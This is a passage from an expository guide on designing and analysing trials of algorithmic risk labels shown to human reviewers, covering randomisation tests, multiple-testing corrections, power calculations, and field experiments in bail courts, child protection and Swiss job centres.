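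### Randomisation tests within reviewers

A randomisation test can check the result without assuming a normal distribution or modelling how reviewers differ. The office keeps every decision as it was, randomly picks again which 25 of each reviewer's 50 claims count as "labelled", and recalculates the gap in accuracy. It does this 10,000 times. If 240 of the repetitions show a gap of at least 4 points in either direction, p is 0.024.

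If the label never affected whether a decision was right, each claim would have had the same result in either group, so the office could just as easily have got any of the reshuffled results. Each reviewer's claims are reshuffled only with each other, so a strict or careless reviewer can't distort the comparison.

Each new random assignment must follow the same rules as the original. An office that randomised households must reassign all of a household's claims together. Grimon and Mills got p = 0.04 from a test of this kind on their main measure, an index of harm to children, and p = 0.046 from a regression with standard errors clustered by household. When two such different methods agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the assumptions of either.

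If the office randomises whole reviewers, there may be too few possible draws to produce a small p-value. Six reviewers can be split into a labelled group of three and an unlabelled group of three in only 20 ways. Even if every labelled reviewer did better than every unlabelled one, 2 of the 20 draws would be at least as extreme, counting both directions, so p could never be below 0.10. With eight reviewers split evenly, there are 70 possible draws and the smallest possible p is 0.03. Hemming and Taljaard accordingly give eight clusters as the minimum, but say that trials with more are much more likely to be useful.

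Imai and colleagues also used a randomisation test to check for spillover in the Dane County data. They put the hearing dates in order, kept the real assignments for every second date, and redrew the assignments for the other dates by simulated coin toss. They tested whether the judge's decisions on the unchanged dates depended on how many cases on the previous date had come with a printout. The p-value was 0.71.

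### Testing several measures

The benefit office has at least five results it could test. They appear below from the smallest p-value to the largest.

| Measure | Change with labels | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | +13 points | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on mislabelled claims | −30 points | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| False negatives | −6 points | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0167 |
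| Accuracy on all claims | +4 points | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| False positives | +2 points | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the risk of even one false alarm at or below 5 percent, but it is stricter than necessary. With this correction, the gain in overall accuracy is no longer significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and misses fewer real effects, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Overall accuracy passes narrowly, with a p-value of 0.024 against a threshold of 0.025, and a result this close deserves caution under either method.

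A single main measure needs no correction if the office registered it in advance. If that measure was overall accuracy, the office can report p = 0.024 uncorrected and apply Holm's method to the other four measures. If the office registered no main measure, it can't avoid the correction by choosing overall accuracy afterwards.

Researchers can also combine measures that should move together into one index, which replaces several tests with one. Grimon and Mills registered six kinds of hospital visit linked to the maltreatment of children. All six fell, though none significantly on its own, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.59. An index that weighted them equally had p = 0.046. But Grimon and Mills hadn't specified the index in advance, and a simple count of the visits gave p = 0.10, so the result is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a registered index.

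Comparing the effect of labels across subgroups requires a test of the difference between the effects. Suppose labels raise accuracy by 6 points among experienced reviewers (p = 0.02) and by 3 points among new ones (p = 0.25). These results don't show that labels help only experienced staff. With a standard error of about 2.6 points for each group's effect, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the 3-point difference. The data therefore give the office no good reason to treat the groups differently.

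Such tests are also easy to get wrong in software. Earlier versions of the Colorado paper used a joint test of several groups and reported evidence that the tool reduced disparities between children (p < 0.01). Grimon and Mills later traced this result to a problem with a command in their statistics program and withdrew it after checking it against regressions they had set up by hand. If an office's decision depends on one p-value, a second person should calculate it independently.

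### When the difference is not significant

Suppose a second office runs the same trial, and its reviewers get 800 of 1,000 claims right without labels and 805 of 1,000 right with them. The difference is half a percentage point, with p = 0.78. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 4, so the office can't conclude that labels have no effect. They could be causing as many as 30 errors per 1,000 claims or preventing as many as 40.

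An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter. The office decides how large a change it would care about, say 3 points either way, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of 3 points or more and one to rule out a loss of 3 points or more. Both must succeed. With a half-point gain and a standard error of 1.78 points, the test against a loss gives p = 0.02, but the test against a gain gives p = 0.08, so the office can't claim equivalence. With 4,000 claims in each group, the standard error would be half as large, and the same half-point gain would pass both tests easily.

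Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses a 5% significance level. For the second office, the interval runs from −2.4 to 3.4 points. With 4,000 claims in each group, it would run from −1.0 to 2.0 points.

The office must choose the margin based on the consequences of errors, and do so before seeing the data. The Dutch visa experiment, whose 95% interval ran from about −15 to 17 points, would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 20 points, even though 200 additional refusals per 1,000 applications is clearly not negligible.

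Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how often the agency removed children from their homes, but they calculated that the trial had a power of only about 0.2 to detect a change of 15 percent, and they warn against reading much into the null result. Imai and colleagues simulated the power of their spillover test, which checks whether printouts in earlier cases influence a judge's later decisions. Power reached 80 percent only when the odds of a harsher decision were about 2.7 times as high if every case on the previous date had a printout as if none did. The test would probably have missed a weaker influence.

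Even a precise estimate of no change in overall accuracy can hide large effects. Suppose a quarter of the benefit office's labels were wrong, which is the break-even point. Labels would raise the number of right decisions on the 750 correctly labelled claims from 600 to 675, and lower it on the 250 mislabelled claims from 175 to 100. Each group would have 775 right decisions, so the p-value would be 1. But showing the labels would have changed at least 150 decisions and raised the agreement rate by 15 percentage points.

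A milder version of this may have happened in Dane County, where labels raised agreement but didn't significantly change the error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates of the change in errors relatively precise, though they worked with interim data. But they didn't know the right answer for everyone, so they couldn't calculate accuracy on mislabelled cases, where opposing effects of this kind would be clearest.

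## How many cases and reviewers the experiment needs

The benefit office found that labels raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, but it was somewhat lucky to get a clear result with only 1,000 claims in each group. If the true gain is 4 points, a trial of that size has about a 62 percent chance of detecting it, which is called the trial's power. Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80 percent, and they should work out how many cases this takes before they assign any.

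### The formula for two proportions

For two groups of equal size, the number of cases required in each group is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the expected accuracy without the label and *p*₂ the expected accuracy with it. The significance level determines *z*₁, which is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 percent. The power determines *z*₂, which is 0.84 for 80 percent. For a rise from 78.5 to 82.5 percent:

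*n* = 2.8² × (0.785 × 0.215 + 0.825 × 0.175) / 0.04² ≈ 1,535

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly longer formula that produces about 1,540, a difference too small to matter in practice. The size of the effect matters much more, because the formula divides by its square. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases, so a gain of 2 points would take about 6,400 claims per group.

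*Taking a closer look*, a trial of a diagnostic app in urgent care, was designed to detect a rise in doctors' accuracy from 75 to 85 percent. Detecting that rise with 90 percent power required only 335 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. If the app raised accuracy by 4 points instead, a trial of that size would detect the gain less than a quarter of the time.

The office should therefore plan for the smallest effect that would change its decision rather than the effect it hopes to see. Hickey and colleagues point out that a statistician can't choose this number. If managers would keep the labels for a gain of 2 points, the office needs the 6,400 claims or must accept that it may miss such a gain.

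A small trial that finds a significant gain can also overstate it. With 1,000 claims per group, a gap must be at least about 3.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant gain found in a trial of that size will be more than 70 percent too large.

### Why mislabelled cases often set the size

If the office's main measure is accuracy on mislabelled claims, the formula gives the number of mislabelled claims the office needs. The total number of claims it needs depends on how often the algorithm is wrong.

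| Fall in accuracy on mislabelled claims | Mislabelled claims per group | All claims per group if 15% are mislabelled | All claims per group if 5% are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 70% to 40% | 40 | 270 | 800 |
| From 70% to 50% | 91 | 610 | 1,820 |
| From 70% to 60% | 353 | 2,350 | 7,060 |

The office's 150 mislabelled claims per group were more than enough to detect the 30-point loss it found, but they would have detected a 10-point loss only 45 percent of the time. The last column shows that automation bias is harder to measure when the algorithm is better, because its mistakes are rarer.

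The experiment needs even more defendants if the office counts only mislabelled cases whose files contradict the label. In the hypothetical county, 40 in 1,000 defendants met both conditions, so detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent would take about 8,800 defendants per group.

Courts that can't observe what detained defendants would have done also need more cases. Detecting the 3-point fall in total error from the earlier court example would take about 9,400 defendants per group, compared with about 3,100 if the court knew the right answer for every defendant.

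### Oversampling and reweighting

In a live trial, reviewers decide every claim anyway, so the main expense may be finding out which decisions were right. If the office can pay a panel to check only 1,000 claims per group out of a much larger number, it can have the panel check a larger share of the claims that are likely to be mislabelled, such as those with scores near the cut-off. It must identify these claims from facts recorded before assignment and use the same rule in both groups.

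Suppose 30 percent of claims are doubtful in this sense, and 40 percent of the doubtful ones are mislabelled. The office is unlikely to find a group where most labels are wrong, because it could simply reverse the labels in that group. Among the other 70 percent, the routine claims, about 4 percent are mislabelled. A random sample of 1,000 claims would then contain about 150 mislabelled ones, while a sample of 600 doubtful and 400 routine claims would contain about 257.

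Doubtful claims make up 60 percent of the sample but only 30 percent of the caseload, so an unweighted result would mainly describe doubtful claims. To correct for this, the office weights each claim by its type's share of the caseload divided by that type's share of the sample. A doubtful claim counts as 0.5 and a routine claim as 1.75.

Weighting reduces the gain, because the 17 or so mislabelled routine claims carry a fifth of the total weight. The 257 mislabelled claims therefore give about as much precision as 200 randomly chosen ones. To detect the 10-point loss, the panel would have to check about 1,765 claims per group, a quarter fewer than the 2,350 otherwise needed. But the estimate of accuracy over all claims would become less precise, as if the panel had checked about 730 random claims instead of 1,000.

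Oversampling can reduce the number of cases needed by much more when the cases of interest are easy to predict. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a language model that looks for paragraphs about wages, which are rare in the bank's notes on its talks with firms. A simulation compared two ways of estimating the share of these paragraphs that the model finds. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of predicted probability gave an estimate with just over a third of the variance that random sampling gave.

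The benefit also depends on how well the office divides its checks among groups of cases. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) examines Neyman allocation, a rule that takes more cases from groups where results vary more. The rule helped little when results varied about equally within each group. On one image dataset, it assigned too few checks to images the model seemed almost certain to classify correctly, even though results for those images varied considerably. An office could make the same mistake by trusting its routine claims too much and checking too few of them.

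Oversampling the claims that the panel checks is safer than oversampling the claims that reviewers see, because a changed mix of cases can change how people work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, so slowly that only about 1 percent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12 percent. The later session was also plainly an experiment, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result supports the earlier worry that a test with unusually many wrong labels understates automation bias.

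*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* told the people reading the scans that about half of the cases were malignant, so that an undisclosed change in the mix of cases wouldn't distort their judgements. Disclosing the mix is fair to reviewers, but it doesn't recreate normal working conditions.

### Duplicate review and adjustment for case characteristics

In a duplicate review, the number of claims required depends on how often only one of the two reviewers is right, which was 19 percent of the time in the earlier example. To detect a 4-point gain, the office would need:

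*n* = 2.8² × (0.19 − 0.04²) / 0.04² ≈ 925 claims

That makes 1,850 reviews, compared with 3,070 for two separate groups. The office also has to establish the right answer for only 925 claims instead of 3,070, which may be a bigger saving than the reduction in reviews. If the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right in about 31 percent of claims. The office would then need 1,535 claims reviewed twice, which is 3,070 reviews, the same as for two separate groups.

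A pilot can show how often reviewers differ, but a small one estimates the size of the effect poorly. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* used a pilot of 50 patients to plan a comparison of AI with doctors. The AI and the doctors disagreed on half of the patients, and the odds ratio of 1.685 corresponds to a split of about 16 to 9. Tossing 25 fair coins would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in four. A sample size based on such a ratio could be far too small.

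Adjusting for facts recorded before assignment, such as the type of benefit or the claimant's work history, also reduces chance variation. If these facts explain 10 percent of the variation in whether decisions are right, the number of claims needed falls by about 10 percent, from 1,535 to 1,380 per group. A larger reduction is unlikely because such facts seldom predict a reviewer's mistakes well. But the office already has the data, so the adjustment is worth making even if the reduction is small.

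### Why more cases can't replace more reviewers

If the office randomises reviewers rather than individual claims, and each reviewer handles 50 claims, the design effect of 1.98 raises the requirement from 1,535 to about 3,040 claims per group. That would take 61 reviewers per group, and the office had 20.

Giving the 20 reviewers in each group more claims won't solve this. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of reviewers per group must exceed the number of claims required under individual randomisation multiplied by the intraclass correlation, here 1,535 × 0.02, or 30.7. With 20 reviewers per group, power is 36 percent at 50 claims each, 46 percent at 100 and 58 percent at 500, and it never exceeds 62 percent, however many claims they review. Extra claims make the estimate of each reviewer's accuracy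 more precise, but they don't reduce the chance differences between the reviewers assigned to each group. With 40 reviewers per group, about 162 claims each would be enough.

The number of reviewers matters when they respond differently to labels, even if each reviewer has claims in both groups. The next table shows what 80 percent power requires if the result is to apply to future staff. It uses the earlier example, in which the effect averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 8 points between reviewers.

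| Reviewers in total | Claims per group | Claims per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
| 40 | 7,100 | 355 |
| 60 | 3,215 | 107 |
| 100 | 2,235 | 45 |

If the office only wants to know how labels affect its current staff, 1,535 claims per group are enough for any of these reviewer counts.

Radiology studies involve the same trade-off between readers and cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculate how many cases a comparison of two kinds of heart scan would need to reach 80 percent power if every radiologist read every case both ways. With six radiologists it would need 170 cases, and with five it would need 213, but with three even 2,000 would not be enough. If the conclusion had to hold only for the same five radiologists, 126 cases would be enough. They recommend at least four readers for any study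 meant to apply to readers outside it. That is a minimum for estimating how much readers differ, and the benefit office would need many more reviewers.

Reviewers probably differ most on mislabelled cases. In the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions was much wider for inexperienced radiologists than for very experienced ones. If the loss at the benefit office varied between reviewers with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average loss of 10 points would take at least 32 reviewers, no matter how many mislabelled claims each one saw.

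Offices should also allow for reviewers or branches that drop out. In *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, the plan was to sample 60 patient records per group from ten medical practices, for about 79 percent power. The 60 records came from only seven practices per group, so power fell below the plan even though the number of records was the same. An office with too few reviewers can run the trial jointly with other offices, which adds reviewers as well as cases.

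### How unread labels dilute the effect

Suppose a test on closed files, in which every reviewer saw the label, suggests a gain of 4 points. If reviewers in the live trial open the label for only 80 percent of claims, the expected intention-to-treat effect is 3.2 points. The economist David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* that the number of cases needed rises with the inverse square of the share who use the treatment. At 80 percent use, the number is multiplied by 1/0.8², or 1.56, which raises it from 1,535 to about 2,400 claims per group. If reviewers opened only half of the labels, the office would need about four times as many claims as with full use.

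Grimon and Mills could confirm 73 percent use in the Colorado trial. By McKenzie's rule, that rate would nearly double the number of families needed compared with full use.

The measured effect also shrinks if reviewers learn the label for claims in the unlabelled group. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, adjusts the sample size for the difference in take-up between the groups. If reviewers see the label for 80 percent of claims in the labelled group and learn it for 10 percent in the unlabelled group, the difference is 70 points, and the office needs about twice as many claims as it would if reviewers saw every label in the first group and none in the second.

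The rule is too pessimistic if reviewers open labels mainly when the labels will help them. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, McKenzie gives an example in which power falls from 99.7 to 64.7 percent when half of the people use a programme and their use is unrelated to its benefit. If the users are the half who gain most, power falls only to 90.4 percent. But reviewers may not know when a label would help. Overconfident reviewers could gain the most from labels and open the fewest, which would make the dilution worse than the rule predicts. McKenzie still recommends the inverse-square rule as the cautious choice. The office could avoid most of the dilution by displaying the label automatically, but it should do this only if it would also do so after the trial.

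## What field experiments have found in courts, child protection and employment services

At least five field experiments have tested risk labels on officials deciding real cases. One took place in an American bail court, three in American child-protection agencies and one in Swiss job centres. In all five, the official made the final decision. The labels changed some decisions, but officials went against many of the labels, and the Swiss caseworkers responded to the algorithm's predictions in the opposite way to what their agency wanted.

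| Trial | Who decides | What the label says | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | One judge | Three risk scores and a recommendation for or against cash bail | 1,891 first hearings |
| A large Colorado county | Teams of about five social workers | Score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care within two years | 4,681 children |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Similar teams | A similar score | 207 reports in the transcripts |
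| Northampton County | Supervisors | A risk score | 4,752 child referrals |
| Canton of Fribourg, Switzerland | 86 caseworkers | Predicted length of unemployment | 3,183 job seekers |

The Dane County trial randomised cases, and the first Colorado trial randomised households. The Fribourg trial showed caseworkers the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their job seekers. Douglas County randomised teams by day. The county began its trial in February 2019 and planned to run it for a year, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a project page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics.

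### How far labels moved decisions

In Dane County, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The 5.6-point rise in agreement with the tool is the net result of two shifts in opposite directions. The table uses the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, and its intervals come from the simple formula for two proportions.

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail ordered, label hidden | Cash bail ordered, label shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
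|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | +8.3 (0.8 to 15.8) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) | −3.4 (−7.2 to 0.4) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) | +0.4 (−3.5 to 4.3) |

The judge became stricter when the tool recommended cash bail and probably more lenient when it didn't. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so Imai and colleagues reported little overall effect on decisions. An office that counted only how many people its staff detain would have missed the label's influence. When shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge still rejected it in 48 percent of cases.

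Part of the shift may come from other information on the printout rather than the label. According to Imai and colleagues, the printout also listed the defendant's age and the criminal history behind the scores, and the judge got no printout for cases in the unlabelled group. If the printout mentioned an old missed hearing that the prosecutor had left out, the judge may have reacted to that fact rather than the score. The county could have separated the effect of the history from that of the score by giving the judge the history in every case.

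Imai and colleagues also found some signs that the judge used the printout differently for men and women, becoming more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. In the raw counts, the share given cash bail fell from 21 to 16 percent among women and rose from 26 to 28 percent among men. This difference could reflect selective adherence, but the data include only 400 women, and chance could easily explain either change.

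Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report that giving supervisors in Northampton County access to the risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. They found no evidence that this access widened racial disparities.

In the large Colorado county, by contrast, teams investigated about 30 percent of families whether or not they had the score. They also investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, and having the score hardly changed this. If the teams had followed the score mechanically, they would have investigated more high-scoring children and fewer low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills take the absence of this shift as evidence that the teams did not simply follow the score. It is good evidence about the teams' average behavior, but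 it doesn't rule out that some teams deferred to the score while others reacted against it.

The teams' decisions were only weakly related to the score, even though it predicted later harm fairly well. Grimon and Mills point out that the score summarised a family's past and took no account of the new allegation. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and a long record doesn't justify one if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children were also already known to the agency, which in the previous year had investigated 30 percent of those with the top score.

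### What teams said when they disagreed with a score

The transcripts from Douglas County show how teams talked about such conflicts. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Only some teams, chosen at random, had access to the risk score. In a typical discussion, which took about 12 minutes, the team went through the family's history, read the new report and talked it over. Teams with access were supposed to open the score only after reaching a first assessment.

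When the score matched that assessment, the workers noted the match and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. Mid-range scores frustrated the workers. One said of a 12, "I don't know what that means", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed how many children at each score later went into foster care, which would have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

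When the score contradicted them, the workers usually looked for a flaw in the tool. They often said it relied too much on the past, and it did leave out everything in the new report. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Other objections had less basis. Workers guessed that the tool weighted alcohol heavily, though they had little idea how it combined its 460 inputs. Some assumed that it used parents' criminal records, which it didn't.

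Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. The first alleged physical abuse and mentioned cuts that might have come from scratching. The team had decided against an investigation, but after seeing a score of 16, one worker argued that nobody could rule out abuse. The second alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case, so the team saw no need to open another. After seeing a score of 20, a worker felt uneasy about that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation.

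Both teams had reasons beyond the score itself for changing their minds. Seeing the score led them to reconsider evidence they had set aside, which is what an agency would hope for. The transcripts are not enough to determine whether the new decisions were right.

Two changed decisions are also weaker evidence of resistance than they seem, because the teams saw scores for only part of the 207 reports. If that part was half, the score changed about 2 percent of those decisions, with a 95% interval that reaches almost 7 percent. That interval includes the net shift of 5.6 points in Dane County, so the Douglas County teams may have been no more resistant than the judge.

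Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and investigations (p = 0.72). They estimated that the odds of an investigation were about 0.8 times as high when the score was 10 points higher, but the interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.8. The sample was too small to rule out a substantial association in either direction.

Automation bias in the meetings may also keep a team from reconsidering a decision it has already made. Suppose a team wrongly dismisses a report, then sees a low score and moves on. Without the score, somebody might have raised a doubt a minute later. In the transcript, the score would appear to have made no difference. This is a real possibility because workers readily accepted scores that matched their own judgment, and only comparing outcomes between the labelled and unlabelled groups could reveal it.

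The full trial in Douglas County was inconclusive. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills describe a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. They add that the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on children, because of the pandemic and the way the county randomised.

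### A prediction that pushed effort the other way

The Swiss canton of Fribourg wanted its caseworkers to recognise people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions on topics such as the job seeker's motivation and applications, and estimated how many days the person would need to find work. An algorithm combined the answers with administrative records to make its own prediction. For a random half of cases, the caseworker then saw the algorithm's prediction on a gauge that changed colour at 90 and 180 days.

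Caseworkers gave extra attention to the people who needed it least. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) found that caseworkers were significantly more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days when they saw a prediction of 90 days or less, but not when they saw a long prediction. The predictions made little difference to sanctions, places on labour-market programmes or the number of applications caseworkers demanded.

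Cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy cases because these produce quick successes, does not seem to explain this pattern. If caseworkers simply preferred easy cases, those in the unlabelled group should have held more meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, but they did not.

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors in Swiss job centres monitor how long people stay unemployed and discuss the results with staff. Normally a caseworker can attribute a long spell of unemployment to a difficult case, but if the algorithm predicted 60 days and the client is still unemployed after 200, it looks more like the caseworker's failure. Caseworkers therefore work hardest on the promising cases, to keep them within the predicted time. In Arni and Körtner's model, this incentive is strongest when the target is strict but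 within reach. Consistent with this, the extra meetings went mostly to people for whom both the algorithm and the caseworker predicted a short spell.

This explanation fits the data, but it assumes that supervisors looked at the predictions when judging performance, and the experiment didn't vary whether they could. A trial that hid the predictions from supervisors for half of the caseworkers would be a much better test. The researchers also examined four kinds of behaviour in three groups of predictions, and the effect stands out in one of these twelve combinations. It remains when they replace the three groups with a continuous measure, which makes a chance finding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

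In the field, the algorithm's predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. If the caseworkers changed their stated estimates only modestly after seeing the algorithm's, that was the right response, though they couldn't know at the time how little its predictions explained. It is unclear whether they did, because Arni and Körtner have caseworkers' estimates from both before and after for only 37 percent of cases. The second estimate also came about three months after the first, when the caseworker had learned much more about the person.

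A nearly worthless prediction therefore changed what caseworkers did while barely changing what they said they believed. An office could miss this effect if it asked reviewers only whether a label had altered their estimates. The office would also be wrong to assume that a "high risk" label always leads to more action, since here the favourable label led to more action.

### Whether decisions got better

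Dane County's data show no improvement in accuracy but don't rule one out. In this trial, an error is either cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or a signature bond for someone who then got into trouble. Nobody can count the first kind, but the subtraction explained earlier gives the change in total error. The following results apply it to the counts in Imai and colleagues, without adjusting for the defendants' characteristics.

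| Outcome that defines an error | Change in error rate with the label, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.8 | −6.6 to 8.1 |
| New crime | −1.7 | −9.0 to 5.5 |
| New violent crime | +2.0 | −3.0 to 7.0 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues, who do adjust for such characteristics, also find no significant change. Both analyses use interim data. The county assigned cases for about 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and these results cover the first 12 months of hearings, with a year of follow-up for each. If hearings continued at the same rate, the full data would contain about two and a half times as many cases and narrow the intervals by more than a third, but would still cover only one court.

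The judge would probably have made worse decisions by always following the tool. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge ordered it in about 25 percent. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendation alone makes significantly more errors than the judge for both missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would impose more unnecessary cash bail. The finding is firmer for violent crime than for missed dates, where it fits poorly with their own analysis of how to weigh the two errors, described earlier. That analysis clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail is considerably worse than a missed date.

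The evidence from the large Colorado county is more favourable. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions can influence less easily than its own files. Children whose teams could see the algorithm's score were 0.05 standard deviations lower on a harm index that combines six kinds of hospital visit (95% interval about 0.001 to 0.099, p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others.

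Injury-related admissions, one of the six components, fell 21 percent, from 0.166 to about 0.132 per child, but the confidence interval runs from a 43 percent drop to a 2 percent rise (p = 0.068). The researchers counted visits starting 30 days after assignment, as preregistered.

The researchers had not registered the index in advance, nor the most striking result. In the unlabelled group, 1.5 percent of children were in the worst 1 percent of the index, and the share was 60 percent lower in the labelled group (p below 0.005), a difference of roughly 20 children. Some children in the worst 1 percent scored up to 29 standard deviations above the average, so a few of them could account for much of the overall difference in the index. The effect also looks larger, at 0.062 standard deviations, among children who entered in the first year and whom the researchers could follow for longer, but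 they chose that sample after the fact too.

Other checks support the result. A temporary fault hid the score from the team for 11 percent of the children in the labelled group, and these children did about as well as those in the unlabelled group. The score also didn't reduce hospital visits in general, which suggests that families weren't just seeking less care. Overall, the evidence makes a benefit more likely than not, though its size is very uncertain.

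In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues report fewer later maltreatment referrals when supervisors had the score. Children may have been safer, but the score also increased foster placements, and teachers and neighbours have less reason to report parents whose child has left home. Referrals could therefore fall even if some placements were unjustified. The result may also depend on who does the reporting. In Colorado, later referrals fell by 5 percent overall, which wasn't significant. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5 percent (p = 0.20), while those from educators rose by 7.6 percent (p = 0.47).

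In Fribourg, people predicted to be unemployed only briefly left unemployment sooner when their caseworkers saw the prediction. Their later earnings and their risk of becoming unemployed again didn't change noticeably, so they probably hadn't rushed into worse jobs. The extra meetings may well have helped them, though the canton had intended to help other people. By speeding up their exits, showing caseworkers the predictions would also have made the short predictions look more accurate than they were.

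### How a score might help without being followed

Grimon and Mills argue that the Colorado result arose because the teams got better at choosing whom to investigate within each range of scores. The teams did not investigate more families or shift towards those with high scores, so neither change can explain the result.

The main test compares harm among the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of children at the start, so if the uninvestigated children in the labelled group come to less harm, the teams in that group must have been better at recognising who was safe. These children scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p about 0.07).

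The agency sometimes sent a family visitor, offered voluntary services or passed the matter to the police when it did not investigate, although the argument assumes that it did nothing in these cases. Grimon and Mills found no overall increase in these responses, but they concede that the agency may have targeted them better, which could also have reduced harm.

A second test avoids this problem by looking at the families that teams did investigate, and it gives the clearest sign that teams chose better in the labelled group. Investigators found an injury in 6 percent of the investigated children in the unlabelled group and about 11 percent in the labelled group, a difference of 5.1 points (95% interval 1.0 to 9.2). The investigators didn't normally know the score, so they had no obvious reason to search harder in one group.

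There are some hints in the meeting notes about how the score helped. Teams with the score more often used words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (up 4.3 points, p = 0.039), and perhaps more often discussed siblings and custody (up 4.1 points, p = 0.059). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases. Where the notes contained expressions of uncertainty, the score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations, and elsewhere it had no visible effect.

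The researchers chose the word lists with this explanation in mind, so the notes are a weak test of it. The trial also cannot show that the particular number mattered, because any score on the screen might have reminded the team to think about the family's history. Testing that possibility would require a third group of teams that gets a summary of the history without a score.

### Why the trials came out differently

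The two Colorado counties are the easiest to compare, because they used similar tools from the same developers and left the decision to similar teams. But the teams saw the score at different times. In the larger county, a worker read out the allegation and somebody looked up the score before the team deliberated and reached agreement. In Douglas County, the team was supposed to make a first assessment before opening the score. People who have already stated a view in front of colleagues may prefer finding fault with a score to changing their minds. This could explain why the score seems to have changed the discussion more in the larger county than in Douglas County. However, the counties also differed in other ways, and no trial has randomised when teams see the score.

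The form of the label probably matters too. The Dane County judge got a recommendation for the decision at hand, while the child-protection teams had to decide for themselves whether a score of 12 meant "investigate". Supervisors in Northampton County also responded mostly at the top of the scale, where a score is easiest to interpret, as one would expect if people treat extreme scores as advice and ignore the others.

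Most of these officials also had information that the algorithm did not use. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the tool's designers had left out partly because the state's servers didn't store the text. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour helped, because workers who know exactly what a score leaves out can tell when to set it aside. The Douglas County transcripts partly support this view. Workers there had good reasons for rejecting some scores because of the missing information, but they could also use it as an excuse to reject any score they disliked.

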